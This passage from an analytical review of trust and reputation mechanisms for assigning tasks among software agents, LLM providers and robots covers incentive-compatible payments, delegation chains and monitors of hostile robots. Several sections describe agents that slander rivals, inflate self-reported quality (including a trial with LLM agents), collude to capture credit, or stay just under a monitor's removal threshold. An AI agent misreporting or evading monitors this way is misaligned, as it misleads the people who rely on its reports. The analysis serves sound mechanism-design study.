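| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

K should win, and J earns nothing if it reports honestly. But if J reports 0 for K, K's average falls to 0.3 and J wins. The truster leaves out J's reports when it calculates J's payment, so it takes K's probability to be the 0.6 that K reported for itself. J therefore expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by misreporting K.

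Ramchurn and colleagues remove this gain by giving every agent a stake in the result, including the agents that do no work. The winner $i$ and each other agent $k$ receive

$$r_i=V\mu-B_i,\qquad r_k=V\mu-\hat c_i-B_k$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the cost that the winner reported. The deduction $B$ may differ between agents, but it can't depend on an agent's own reports. Once the winner has covered its cost, every agent expects the total surplus minus its own deduction. J now expects $0.8-B$ if it is honest and $0.7-B$ if it slanders K, so it prefers K to win.

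The deductions determine how much this costs the truster. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest deducting the best surplus the other agents could produce if the agent's own reports were as damaging as possible. J could cut K's average to 0.3 by reporting 0, and K could do the same to J, so each has a deduction of 0.3 and expects to receive 0.5. The truster then pays 1.0 on average for work worth 0.8. If the truster knows that no agent's probability is below 0.6 and rejects lower reports, the deductions rise to 0.6. Each agent then expects to receive 0.2, and the truster keeps 0.4. Raising the deductions further would save the truster more, but agents would start refusing to take part.

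Paying agents that do no work also gives owners a reason to register more of them. The truster can prevent this by giving unknown agents no weight in the trust function, since the suggested deduction then cancels their whole expected payment. However, the truster then learns nothing from honest newcomers.

### What the proofs cover

Ramchurn and colleagues prove that their rule makes honest reporting optimal and produces the best allocation, and that suitable deductions keep every agent from expecting a loss. As in Porter's model, the agents care only about average profit, and all of them must agree on whether a task succeeded. If each agent treats the others' reports as true, honesty is best whatever the others report. Otherwise, it is best only when the others are honest.

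The proofs also assume that the trust function gives the right probability when everyone is honest. An agent that believes the result will be wrong has a reason to distort its report. Suppose J knows that K's real probability is 0.7, but K honestly reports 0.9. If J also reports honestly, the average is 0.8. J's payment depends on the task going to the agent that is really best, so J would do better to report 0.5, which brings the average to 0.7.

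The mechanism covers only one round of bidding. With repeated rounds, an agent might accept losses at first to drive out its competitors, or spread damaging reports about them. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest letting agents learn the trust function and the probabilities before the auction starts. That would not suit A, because it learns about translators mainly from the jobs it assigns.

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, ask which ways of combining reports keep honesty optimal, provided that the other agents are honest. Their answer is that the trust function must be multilinear. If all the reports except $q$ stay fixed, the combined score has to follow a straight line as $q$ changes:

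$$f(q)=q\,f(1)+(1-q)\,f(0)$$

A weighted average with fixed weights meets this condition, and so does the product of all the reports. The median does not, and neither does a filter that drops outliers or, like TRAVOS, makes a witness's weight depend on its latest report.

Zhao and colleagues state that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, whereas the 2009 paper says that any trust function will work. They omit the proof for trust functions, and their sketch explains only why multilinear functions are sufficient. For a single task, the 2009 argument seems to hold for any function. If the combined score is the winner's real probability of success, every agent expects the same surplus minus a fixed deduction, however the truster calculated the score. A weighted average is safe on either account, but the case against filters is weaker because it relies on the condition being necessary.

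The agents' valuations must also be multilinear in the probabilities of success, a condition that Zhao and colleagues prove is both necessary and sufficient for truthful reporting. If certain failure is worth 0 to an agent and certain success is worth 100, a 90% chance of success must be worth 90. Someone who books a taxi to catch a flight breaks this condition, because they will pay more than a tenth of the fare to avoid a one-in-ten chance of being stranded. With such customers, some agents can gain by misreporting.

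### The computing cost

With a single task, the truster only has to compare a few numbers. Ramchurn and colleagues' general mechanism lets many trusters request combinations of tasks and many agents bid for them, so the value of a request depends on which agent does each part. If 20 trusters each request the same five tasks and 15 agents bid for all of them, there are $20\times15^5$, or about 15 million, ways to fill the individual requests.

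Finding the best allocation is NP-complete, so all known exact methods can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Ramchurn and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer programme, a set of yes-or-no decisions with linear constraints, and ran it through a commercial solver. On a computer of the time, this handled cases with about 200,000 possible allocations within 40 seconds. The next table gives the solver's running times with 20 trusters and 15 bidders, not all of which bid for every task.

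| Tasks | Longest running time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

Going from eight tasks to ten multiplied the computation time by about 108, so a computer a hundred times as fast could handle only about two more tasks in the same time. Calculating the payments adds to this time because the truster has to solve further versions of the problem to find each agent's deduction. The mechanism is therefore practical for small auctions, but a busy market of agents would need approximate methods. Ramchurn and colleagues leave open how to design approximate methods that keep agents reporting truthfully.

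### When the truster's check is unreliable

In all these payment rules, the truster knows whether the task succeeded. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, drop that assumption for auctions in which language-model providers bid to answer a question. They keep Porter's formula but replace the task's outcome with the judgment of the truster's evaluator. Providers then bid according to their chance of passing the evaluation, which may differ from their chance of answering correctly.

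Suppose the film company's check passes every good set of images but also 60% of the bad ones. Agent 1's chance of passing is then 0.8 and agent 2's is 0.96. Their honest bids are 140 and 138, so agent 1 wins, and the real surplus falls from 120 to 50. If the check passed only 20% of the bad sets, the bids would be 80 and 126, and agent 2 would still win. A check that passes bad work helps less reliable agents most, because they produce more of it.

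Chen and colleagues prove that the lost surplus is at most proportional to the errors in the evaluation and in the providers' predictions of it. Providers do best to bid their real expectation of passing, as long as they would learn nothing new about their own chances from the competing bids.

The auction was tested on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on six benchmarks. Small neural networks predicted each model's chance of success and bid on its behalf. On a measure that averages quality over a range of costs, the auction beat five centralised methods on all six benchmarks. It scored 0.805 on programming, against 0.775 for the next best method, and 0.673 on mathematics, against 0.656. On the other four benchmarks its lead was 0.005 or less. The networks always bid honestly, so the test provides no evidence on whether the auction would stop real providers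 from cheating.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

A protocol that lets agents publish quality ratings but doesn't pay them for results is close to the simple scheme in which every agent claims a probability of 1. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* reports a simulation that compared three ways of assigning 100 tasks among ten agents, whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven agents reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest ratings in the pool.

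| How the truster chose | Average quality | Share of tasks to inflating agents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| By the agents' own ratings | 0.55 | 100% |
| By true quality | 0.95 | 0% |

The agents' own ratings led to worse results than random choice because the setup placed the inflating agents at the top. A more informative test varied the share of dishonest agents, how much they exaggerated and the number of agents. Self-reported ratings did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of the agents inflated their ratings by a moderate or large amount. In the other combinations, the honest agents' ratings were informative enough to make up for the false ones.

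A small trial with real models compared Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. The claimed quality was 0.95 for the restricted copy, 0.85 for Sonnet, and 0.80 for the normal Haiku. Sonnet graded the answers to ten reasoning tasks from 1 to 10. Choosing by claimed quality always selected the restricted copy and scored 8.90. Choosing by true quality always selected Sonnet and scored 9.30, the same as random choice, even though Sonnet was grading its own answers. A gap of 0.4 points over ten tasks is weak support for the simulation.

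The proposed remedy is to label each rating with its origin, so that a truster can ignore ratings that come only from the agent itself. The labels distinguish an agent's own claim from performance the system has observed, a certificate from a trusted third party, and an external benchmark result. But the experiment did not include a working certificate system. The simulation gave the truster each agent's true quality, so 0.95 is the most such labels could achieve. An actual certificate could be out of date or cover a different kind of task.

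Paying agents by result would discourage the same exaggeration without certificates. For example, if quality were the probability of success and all agents had equal costs, an agent with a true quality of 0.55 could exaggerate to win a task over an honest agent with a quality of 0.95. Under Porter's rule, it would then lose 40% of the task's value on average.

Where such payments are impractical, A could use a rating as the base rate, as it can with a stereotype, and correct it using the agent's record. An agent that claimed 0.95 and then succeeded in 11 of 20 jobs would have a score of 0.59, though it would still have won its first few jobs because of the false claim.

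## Assigning credit and blame in chains and teams

A's log and the payment rules both attribute each outcome to one agent. But the agent that A hires may pass the document on to another agent, or several agents may each do part of the job. When the job fails, A has to decide whose score to lower and by how much.

Suppose A gives a document to an agency, the agency passes it to a subcontractor, the subcontractor passes it to a translator, and the translation is bad. The agency, subcontractor and translator are software agents that form a delegation chain. Each has succeeded at 8 of 10 earlier jobs, so its beta score is 9/12, or 0.75. If A adds a failure of weight $w$ to an agent's record, that agent's score falls to $9/(12+w)$.

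*Sub-delegation and Trust* (Burnett and Oren, 2012) compares six ways of setting the weights. The table shows the new scores, with 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 as one simple choice for the rising and falling weights.

| Who gets the blame | Agency | Subcontractor | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last agent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Only the first agent | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All equally, 1/3 each | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
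| Weights rising along the chain | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Weights falling along the chain | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All in full, weight 1 each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Burnett and Oren's own example supports weights that rise along the chain. Alice asks Bob to book a hotel, Bob asks Charlie, Charlie asks Debbie, and Debbie books a bad one. Burnett and Oren say that, intuitively, Bob has done nothing wrong, so Alice should lose more trust in Charlie than in Bob, and most of all in Debbie.

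Splitting the blame this way is reasonable, but A needs its scores to predict future results. If every job an agent handles has the same weight, splitting the blame only slows A's learning, because the agent's successes count for less too. The weights change the long-run score when an agent does some jobs itself and passes on others. Suppose the agency does half of A's documents itself and gets 90% of them right, while only 50% of those it passes on come back right.

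| Weight of the jobs the agency passes on | Agency's score in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.90 |

A gets a good translation from the agency 70% of the time, so A needs the full-weight score to decide whether to hire it again. The score of 0.90 measures how well the agency translates, which is useful only if A can insist that the agency do the work itself. Choosing a translator and translating are different skills, so A could keep a task-specific score for each.

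### What the 2012 simulation found

In Burnett and Oren's simulation, each agent was better at some classes of task than at others and could communicate with only some of the other agents. It could decline a task, do it, or pass it to a linked agent, depending on its own ability and its trust in the agents it was linked to. Agents used subjective logic, without witness reports, to update their scores for everyone further down the chain. Over 500 steps, the falling-weight and full-weight schemes appeared to produce the highest average utility across the system. This evidence is modest because Burnett and Oren don't rank the other four schemes, and they report neither the number of agents nor how much the results varied between runs.

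They explain that full weights make performance converge quickly, but they don't say why falling weights did better than the rising ones their hotel example suggests. The reason may be that links between agents limit whom each one can ask. If Alice can't contact Debbie, a precise score for Debbie is of little use to her. She can only choose whether to ask Bob again, and falling weights assign most of the evidence to Bob.

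With full weights, a group of agents could pass a task around among themselves before giving it to a highly trusted agent, and each would get full credit for work it had not done. Burnett and Oren say that falling weights prevent this because every extra step reduces the weight each agent receives. This is only partly right. Falling weights stop a longer chain from creating extra credit, but colluding agents can still take most of the credit available. If three of them put themselves in front of an expert translator and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the three share 0.9 of a success and the expert gets 0.1.

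All the schemes except blaming the first agent also require A to know who was in the chain. If the agency hides that it passed the document on, A can only adjust the agency's score. Burnett and Oren leave chains that are only partly visible to the truster for later work.

### Hiring an agent that is still learning

The agency has to learn which translators are good, just as A has to learn about the agency. Suppose the agency tries ten translators once each and gets five good translations, then settles on one that succeeds 90% of the time. After ten more jobs with nine successes, A's score for the agency is 15/22, or 0.68, although the next job has a 90% chance of success. With a decay factor of 0.9, the score would typically be about 0.74. A truster that judges quickly may drop the agency before it benefits from what the agency learned in its early trials.

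Afanador, Oren and Baptista (2018), in *Delegating via Quitting Games*, model the chain as a game in which each agent that receives the task either carries it out, which ends the game, or passes it on. Policies derived from this game did better than policies that ignored onward delegation. *An Adversarial Algorithm for Delegation* reports that an algorithm of this type also beat bandit rules adapted to chains, on networks of several shapes. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (2023) proposes versions of the bandit rules for the simplest case, in which agents pass a task on without dividing it.

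Real agents also split tasks up. In a model by Baqueta and colleagues, an agent can divide a task and delegate each part, and whoever receives a part can do the same. Agents choose partners based on past performance, reputation and references. Compared with models that treat each delegation as a single episode, this one was particularly effective when agents' behaviour could change. Such changes are a bigger problem in a chain because any agent in it might change. If each of three agents independently has a 5% chance of changing in a given month, the chance that at least one changes is 14%.

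An agent may also delegate work it has the skill to do because it is busy. *Efficient Task Sub-Delegation for Crowdsourcing* gives overloaded workers a rule for when to delegate and to whom, based on their reputation, workload, the price of their effort and their trust in other workers. A failure further down the chain is weak evidence about such a worker's own skill.

### When only the joint result is visible

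Sometimes A knows who contributed but not which part was wrong. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) simulated agents in this position. Fifty agents sat in a ring of cells, each with a feature that was either 0 or 1. In the main tests, an agent had to report the features of its own cell and the two cells beside it. Agents always reported honestly but sometimes misread features, more often in cells farther away. After each round, an agent learned only the fraction $\pi$ of its three answers that were correct.

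For each feature, the agent then updated the beta counts of everyone who had given it a value:

| What the source said | Added to successes | Added to failures |
|---|---|---|
| The value the agent went on to report | $\pi$ | $1-\pi$ |
| The other value | $1-\pi$ | $\pi$ |

Suppose an agent gets the values of two out of three features right. Every source it relied on, including the one that was wrong, gets 0.67 of a success and 0.33 of a failure. If the agent overruled a source that gave the correct value for the third feature, that source gets only 0.33 of a success.

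These errors can average out if the sources' mistakes vary from round to round. A correct value raises the agent's result by 1/3, whatever happens with the other two features. If the other two answers are right 80% of the time, a source that is right with probability $p$, and that the agent always relies on, gets an average success of

$$\frac{p+2\times0.8}{3}$$

This is 0.83 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.70 for one that is right half the time. The ranking is correct, but the difference in accuracy of 0.40 has shrunk to 0.13, and the weaker source's score is too high. With ten features the difference would shrink to 0.04, and the agent would need many more rounds to detect it. The scores are therefore useful for comparing sources that contribute to the same kind of joint job, but they are not probabilities of success.

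The agents in the simulation still learned enough to do well. An agent working alone, which could see only its own cell, got about 67% of its answers right, the highest average it could achieve when it had to guess two features out of three. When it could consult its two neighbours and share evidence with them, it got about 95% right, averaged over 50 runs. Klos and La Poutré measured correct answers, not the accuracy of the trust scores, but an agent could hardly have reached 95% without learning how to use what its neighbours told it.

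More information often reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly when agents could see three cells instead of one, because their observations then conflicted more often, and it fell further when they consulted more agents. It dropped sharply when agents passed on their revised opinions instead of their original observations, because each agent was trying to learn how reliable its sources were while those sources kept changing their answers.

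The agents also did badly when the world changed and they kept relying on their first observations. When one random feature changed at every step, the accuracy of connected agents rose at first and then fell to around 60%. After about 30 rounds, an agent that could see all three of its features did better alone than with neighbours.

A truster that can choose its teams has another way to separate the members' contributions, which is to vary who works with whom. Suppose X, Y and Z do jobs in pairs, each job needs both members to succeed, and their failures are independent. If X and Y succeed together 72% of the time, X and Z 45%, and Y and Z 40%, then

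$$p_X^2=\frac{0.72\times0.45}{0.40}=0.81$$

X's success rate is therefore 0.9, which makes Y's 0.8 and Z's 0.5. If X and Y always worked together, A could learn that they succeed 72% of the time but not which of them was better, no matter how long its log was.

### Keeping the history of who held the task

When a task passes between agents and then fails, blaming the last holder can miss the agent that caused the failure. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a fleet of robot taxis. A central server assigns each passenger request to a robot and may reassign it until a robot picks the passenger up. Hostile robots in the fleet report false positions to attract requests and then don't serve them. By the time a request expires, the server may have reassigned it to an honest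 robot that could not have arrived in time.

The server therefore keeps the full assignment history of each request, including which robots held it, when each assignment began and ended, and when the server expected each robot to arrive. Once a robot has picked up the passenger or the request has expired, the server updates the robots' beta counts, which start from the uniform prior:

- the robot that made the pickup gets 0.25 of a success;
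- if the request expired, its last holder gets 0.25 of a failure;
- every robot that should have arrived before the request ended, but did not make the pickup, gets 0.25 of a failure.

The next table applies these rules to a request that expired after ten minutes. Robot 2 is hostile and took the request from robot 1 by claiming to be closer.

| | Held the request | Expected arrival | Blame under a last-holder rule | Blame using the full history |
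|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, honest | Minutes 0–2 | Minute 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Robot 2, hostile | Minutes 2–7 | Minute 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Robot 3, honest | Minutes 7–10 | Minute 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Using the history correctly places blame on robot 2, but also places it on robot 1, which lost the request before it could arrive. As written, the third rule doesn't check whether a robot still held the request at its expected arrival time. Adding that check would clear robot 1. Robot 3 would still get the last holder's penalty, even though it received the request too late.

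A single request therefore can't identify the hostile robot. Over many requests, honest robots also collect successes from their pickups, while a robot that never serves anyone collects only failures. The server permanently removes a robot when its score is at most 0.1 and there is at least a 60% probability that its true rate is that low. A robot with no pickups needs at least 32 penalties to reach a score of 0.1, since $1/(2+32\times0.25)=0.1$. Each pickup raises that minimum by nine penalties.

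This leniency protects honest robots but also lets a careful attacker stay in the fleet. A robot that made one pickup for every nine penalties would never reach the threshold. Francos and colleagues tested only attackers that served nobody and left partly cooperative ones to future work.

The fleet simulation used a map of central San Francisco with 1,026 intersections and demand based on real taxi records. Most tests had 35 honest robots and ran for two simulated days, with results averaged over 100 samples of demand. Without monitoring, one hostile robot was enough to make unserved and cancelled requests keep growing in a fleet that could otherwise meet demand.

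Francos and colleagues compared a test based on the behavioural record, a test of whether the reported positions were plausible, and a monitor that used both tests and removed a robot if it failed either one.

| Monitor | What it did well | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Position check only | Found some attackers early | Missed attackers whose false positions were close to the truth |
| Behavioural record only | Found attackers with plausible positions and removed no honest robots | Took longer |
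| Both | Lowest cost and fewest attackers left | Removed a small number of honest robots |

The position check had an advantage in these tests because the simulation gave it the robots' true locations as a reference. A real fleet would need an independent source for those locations. The tests also didn't compare the full history with a rule that blamed only the last holder, so they show that behavioural evidence helps but not how much of the benefit comes from the history.

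Removing an attacker didn't undo the harm it had already done. One planner in the tests chose assignments by simulating future demand, and it did badly while it assumed hostile robots would carry out their assignments. If it simulated only ten minutes ahead, cancellations could keep growing even with monitoring. It could recover if it simulated further ahead or had 49 honest robots instead of 35. A fleet with no spare capacity therefore needs to find attackers faster than one that can absorb a backlog.

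Traffic, a broken part or a lost connection looks the same as sabotage in a record of a robot's behaviour, and removing an honest robot reduces the fleet's capacity. Francos and colleagues suggest temporarily suspending a robot or lowering its priority instead of removing it permanently.

### Forming a team from trust scores

A truster can also use individual scores to decide who should work together. *Trusted Kernel-Based Coalition Formation* (Blankenburg, Dash and colleagues, 2005) describes agents that form coalitions, groups whose members do tasks for one another. Each member's expected contribution is the value of the tasks it requests, multiplied by its trust in whoever will do them, minus the cost of the tasks it does itself. A coalition's value is the sum of its members' expected contributions.

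Suppose agent A wants a translation that is worth 100 to it. A trusts agent B to do it with probability 0.8, and the work would cost B 40. B wants a text proofread, which is worth 60 to it. B trusts A to do this with probability 0.9, and the work would cost A 20.

$$A:\;0.8\times100-20=60\qquad\qquad B:\;0.9\times60-40=14$$

The coalition is worth 74, but it would seem to be worth 100 if each agent assumed the other was certain to succeed. The agents calculate this value for every possible coalition and choose the division into groups with the highest total.

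They then share the gains according to the kernel, a solution from cooperative game theory. Under the kernel, no coalition member can make a stronger threat to leave against another than the other can make in return. If A and B have no other partners and would earn nothing alone, each should end up with 37, so A pays B 23. Agents make these payments before the work, so an agent that takes the money and fails keeps it for that round. Its only incentive to do well is that a lower trust score will reduce its later payoffs.

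Blankenburg and colleagues tested the method with six agents in coalitions of up to three, across 200 rounds with new tasks, values and costs each time. The agents pooled their estimates of one another's reliability. They found the best division after about 167 rounds, and their payoffs took slightly longer to settle. This is slow for such a small group, though the changing tasks made learning harder. Checking every coalition also quickly becomes impractical as the group grows, because six agents can form 63 coalitions and 30 can form more than a billion. Limiting coalition size reduces this number.

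In this model, a coalition's value is a sum over separate tasks, so its expected value is correct even if the members tend to fail together. Failing together can make the expected value wrong when a job needs every member to succeed, or when several agents do the same task as backups for one another. A truster might then multiply their scores, which assumes that they fail independently.

Suppose three translators work on a set of documents, and one document in ten has a damaged source file that makes all three fail. On the rest, each translator succeeds independently 88.9% of the time, so each has an overall success rate of 80%. The table compares the real probability with the estimate from multiplying the translators' scores.

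| | Multiplying the scores | Real probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | $0.8^3=0.512$ | $0.9\times0.889^3=0.632$ |
| At least one succeeds | $1-0.2^3=0.992$ | $0.9\times(1-0.111^3)=0.899$ |

If a contract has three parts that must all be right, multiplying underestimates the team's chance of success. With a value of 100 and a total price of 55, A would turn down a job with an expected profit of 8. If A instead gives the same document to all three agents as a precaution, multiplying greatly underestimates the risk of failure. A would expect to get no usable translation for one document in 125, but this would actually happen for about one in ten.

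Correlation can also change which team is best. Three other translators that each succeed only 75% of the time, but fail independently, would produce at least one good translation 98% of the time. They are better backups than the three with higher scores, but worse for the three-part contract, because all three would succeed together just 42% of the time.

To correct the estimate for two agents, A needs the correlation $r$ between their outcomes on the same jobs:

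$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example $r$ is 0.44, so any two translators both succeed 71% of the time instead of 64%, and both fail 11% of the time instead of 4%. To estimate $r$, A needs outcomes from both agents on the same or matching jobs, which a log doesn't provide if each document went to only one agent. With 20 agents there are also 190 pairs and 1,140 possible teams of three, so A will have little or no evidence about most of them. It can group agents by what they share, such as a source file, an owner or a language model. When team members are meant to back one another up, A can then treat a team with a common weak point as less safe than the members' separate scores suggest.

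## What simulated teams gain and lose

An agent can also harm a team through the advice it gives other members. *Exploring the effects of agent trust and benevolence* (1999) simulated an organisation whose members exchange advice while they work. Each agent rated the advice it received, used the ratings to judge how far to trust each sender, and decided on that basis which messages to accept and which to send. The researchers varied whether agents were honest, whether they were benevolent, the size of the group, the ratio of liars to honest agents, and the stability of the environment.

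Groups of honest agents did better than groups of liars. In mixed groups, one to three liars lowered the organisation's performance under every condition, even though all the agents could learn to distrust them. An agent has to receive some bad advice from a liar before it has a reason to stop listening. Benevolent groups did worse when the environment was unstable, perhaps because honest advice goes out of date when conditions change and forgiving agents keep acting on it.

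Every agent in the study judged its advisers, so the results measure how much liars harm a team that uses trust, not how much worse the team would have done without trust.

### Trust against price and advertised quality

Griffiths's grid simulation compares trust with other ways of choosing a partner. The table gives averages over its ten runs of 15,000 tasks each.

| How agents chose a partner | Failures per run | Raw cost, 1 = lowest |
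|---|---|---|
| Lowest advertised cost | 3,902 | 1 |
| Highest advertised quality | 1,313 | 2 |
| At random | Under 600 | 3 |
| Single trust score | Under 600, joint fewest | 4 |
| Four trust scores, on a fine scale | Under 600, joint fewest | 5 |

Griffiths shows the last three failure counts only on a graph whose scale ends at 600. Trust therefore prevented at least 700 failures per run compared with choosing by advertised quality, and at least 3,300 compared with choosing by price. But it can have prevented at most 600 failures (4% of the tasks) compared with choosing at random. Trust did better than advertised quality mostly because the advertisements misled the agents so badly.

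Keeping four scores (success, cost, timeliness and quality) led to no fewer failures than keeping one. When the trust scale had only two levels, the four-score method did slightly worse than random choice. This is probably because most candidates then had the same trust levels, so the choice between them depended on their advertised cost and quality.

The benefit of the extra scores was about 30% higher quality once the scale had more than about 20 levels. Agents using these scores also paid the highest raw cost, but that figure covers only successful tasks. Griffiths argues that trust is usually cheaper overall once failures and poor work are included, but gives no figures for the total. A truster that can cheaply repeat a failed task might still prefer the cheaper partners.

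The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having four scores. Agents with a single score compared exact values and ended up with one partner for each type of task, while agents with four scores rounded them into levels and also considered advertised cost and quality. Griffiths didn't test a single score rounded in the same way, so the simulation can't show which of these differences raised the quality.

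In further tests, Griffiths varied the weights in the four-score method across three populations. Reliable or highly reliable agents made up 80% of the first, 40% of the second and 15% of the third. The weights mattered little in the first population, where most partners were good. In the third, agents that weighted only success had the fewest failures, while those that weighted only cost or only quality had the most. Agents that weighted only cost had the lowest costs in the third population, but in the first they had higher costs than agents that weighted only quality or only success.

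### Robots that auction their tasks

In *Trust as a Metric for Auction-based Task Assignment*, Grillo, Carpin and colleagues at the University of Genoa and the University of California, Merced, studied robots that can misjudge one another's work. In their system, a robot auctions each task it needs done and gives it to the bidder with the highest estimated success rate. If no bidder reaches a threshold, the robot asks a person for help. Other robots watch the work and vote on whether it succeeded. The system scores a robot's ability to do a task separately from its ability to check it, because a robot may be able to check a task that it can't do.

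In most of the simulations, three robots with fixed success rates competed for three kinds of task, with 333 auctions for each kind. The auctioneer used a robot's self-reported success rate until the robot had done that kind of task 50 times, then switched to the observed rate. Another version used the upper end of a 90% confidence interval around the observed rate, which favours robots with short records.

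Grillo and colleagues report no tests without trust, but the success rates are fixed, so trust can still be compared with other ways of choosing a robot. In the next table, the trust column gives the totals of their reported outcomes, except in the fourth row, which is an estimate. The other two columns give the expected results of choosing at random and of always choosing the best robot.

| Robots and method | Random choice | Trust | Best robot |
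|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect, two at 70%, all claiming 100% | 80% | 91% | 100% |
| Each robot at 90%, 60% and 30% on different tasks, all claiming 100% | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| One perfect but claiming 80%, two at 70% claiming 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| The same, but the perfect robot claims 60% | 80% | About 70% | 100% |
| One perfect, two at 70%, using the upper bound | 80% | 98% | 100% |

In the first three rows, assigning jobs by trust achieved about half the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have. Most of the remaining gap comes from the trial period, when robots that overstated their ability got 50 jobs of each kind before their records counted.

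The fourth row shows how this method can do worse than choosing at random. The two weaker robots won every auction during their trials, and their observed rates then settled near 70%. This was still above the 60% that the perfect robot claimed, so the perfect robot never got a job and the auctioneer never learned that its claim was too low.

The upper-bound method avoided this because every robot without a record started with an upper bound of 100%. It had 15 failures in 999 jobs, compared with 97 in the third row, where the robots had the same success rates. The method works like the upper confidence bounds used in bandit problems. The large difference in failures suggests that exploration matters more here than the formula for the score, but the figures appear to come from a single run of each version.

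### When the observers are wrong

Grillo and colleagues next let some robots misreport what they saw. Five robots had success rates of 50%, 50%, 60%, 75% and 90%, and the two weakest ran the auctions. Both auctioneers used the upper-bound method, but one relied on its own observations while the other pooled everyone's estimates. Choosing robots at random would have given a success rate of 65%, and always choosing the best one, 90%.

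| Accuracy of the observers | Auctioneer using its own observations | Auctioneer using pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioneers guess, the other three are always right | 67% | 88% |
| Auctioneers are always right, the other three guess | 83% | 85% |
| Auctioneers are always right, the other three are always wrong | 90% | 54% |

Pooling greatly helped an auctioneer that couldn't judge results for itself. Without it, that auctioneer did little better than chance and gave the best robot only 3 of its 333 jobs. Three observers that guessed didn't harm the pooled estimates, because their errors were random and they agreed with the accurate observers less often than the accurate observers agreed with each other.

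Three observers that were always wrong did serious harm. The system weights each robot's opinion by how often the others agree with it:

$$\frac{\text{number agreeing}-\text{number disagreeing}}{\text{number agreeing}+\text{number disagreeing}}$$

Each robot counts itself among those agreeing. The three wrong observers therefore had a weight of (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and the two accurate ones had a weight of −0.2, so the system counted accurate opinions in reverse. For a robot with true success rate $p$, the accurate observers report $p$ and the others report $1-p$. With plenty of evidence, the pooled estimate is

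$$\frac{3\times0.2\,(1-p)-2\times0.2\,p}{3\times0.2-2\times0.2}=3-5p$$

This value falls as $p$ rises, so the worst robot ranks first. Grillo and colleagues consider it rather unrealistic for a majority to always be wrong, but one owner could create such a majority with a Sybil attack.

In a larger test, 50 robots had success rates from 51% to 100% and judged others' work with accuracy in the same range. After more than 14,000 jobs, the pooled estimates closely reflected the robots' real abilities, but on a compressed scale. The robot that never failed had an estimate of 0.83, and the one that failed most often had 0.51. The estimates could therefore rank the robots but not serve as probabilities. The auctioneer also assigned these jobs at random to gather evidence about every robot, so the test did not show whether the estimates improved the allocation.

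Grillo and colleagues tried the system on three humanoid robots, a NAO and two Peppers. The jobs were to speak two reminders aloud, one to take medicine and one to drink water. The other robots checked the result with speech recognition, while the speaker always counted its own attempt as a success. Each Pepper auctioned one of the reminders 30 times.

When every robot spoke at 20% volume, they couldn't understand one another. Each Pepper that used only its own observations gave itself 28 of its 30 jobs, because it had recorded only its own attempts as successes. When the NAO spoke at full volume and the Peppers at 20%, the NAO got 28 of the 30 jobs for each reminder if observations were pooled. Without pooling, the Peppers kept 22 and 19 for themselves.

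Pooling also made the robots overreact to chance errors. With all three at full volume, one Pepper got only one of the 30 jobs for its own reminder after another robot misheard its first attempt. The trials show how trust moved work between the robots, but they did not measure whether a person could hear the reminders, so they cannot show whether trust improved the service.

### Teams of people and robots

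*Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Obi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated search and rescue by teams of people and robots. Each run placed ten points of interest, such as survivors or hazards, at random on a map 100 metres square. The simulated agents learned by trial and error when to move to a point, work on it or wait. An agent's trust score was one input to this choice. The first version of the study compared four trust models with a setup that didn't use trust, using 100 runs for each combination of model and team.

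The two smaller teams completed about the same share of tasks with and without a trust model. Teams of two people and two robots completed 35% without one and 33% to 35% with one. Teams of five people and five robots completed 60% without one and 60% to 63% with one. Teams of ten people and ten robots completed 82% with either of the two best trust models, more than they did without one. Obi and colleagues concluded that trust helps most in large teams.

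That conclusion is weak because the terrain changed along with team size. The small team worked on flat ground, the medium one on rough ground and the large one among dense obstacles. The differences between models were also small compared with the variation between runs. In the large team, tasks took an average of 48.99 seconds with the fastest model and 49.14 with the next fastest, a gap of about a ninth of its standard error.

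A later revision of the study gave very different results. It added two more trust models, changed the model that Obi and colleagues had designed, and ran each combination 50 times.

| Team | Without trust | Five earlier trust models | The researchers' revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 robots | 19% | 19–20% | 100% |
| 5 people, 5 robots | 41% | 39–41% | 100% |
| 10 people, 10 robots | 62% | 60–64% | 100% |

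The revised model's lead over the version without trust was widest in the smallest team, at 81 percentage points, and narrowest in the largest, at 38. This reversed the earlier pattern.

The perfect scores are also poor evidence that the trust score helped. The revised model could override an agent's learned choice, hold an agent back when a teammate suited the task better, and increase an agent's skill after a success. Any of these features might have improved the results without a trust score. The average completion times, between 0.32 and 0.45 seconds, are hard to reconcile with a simulation in which each step lasts one second and no agent moves faster than two metres per second. The gains came with much more movement and many more collisions. In the largest team, the collision rate was 42.8, compared with 13.6 for the next highest.

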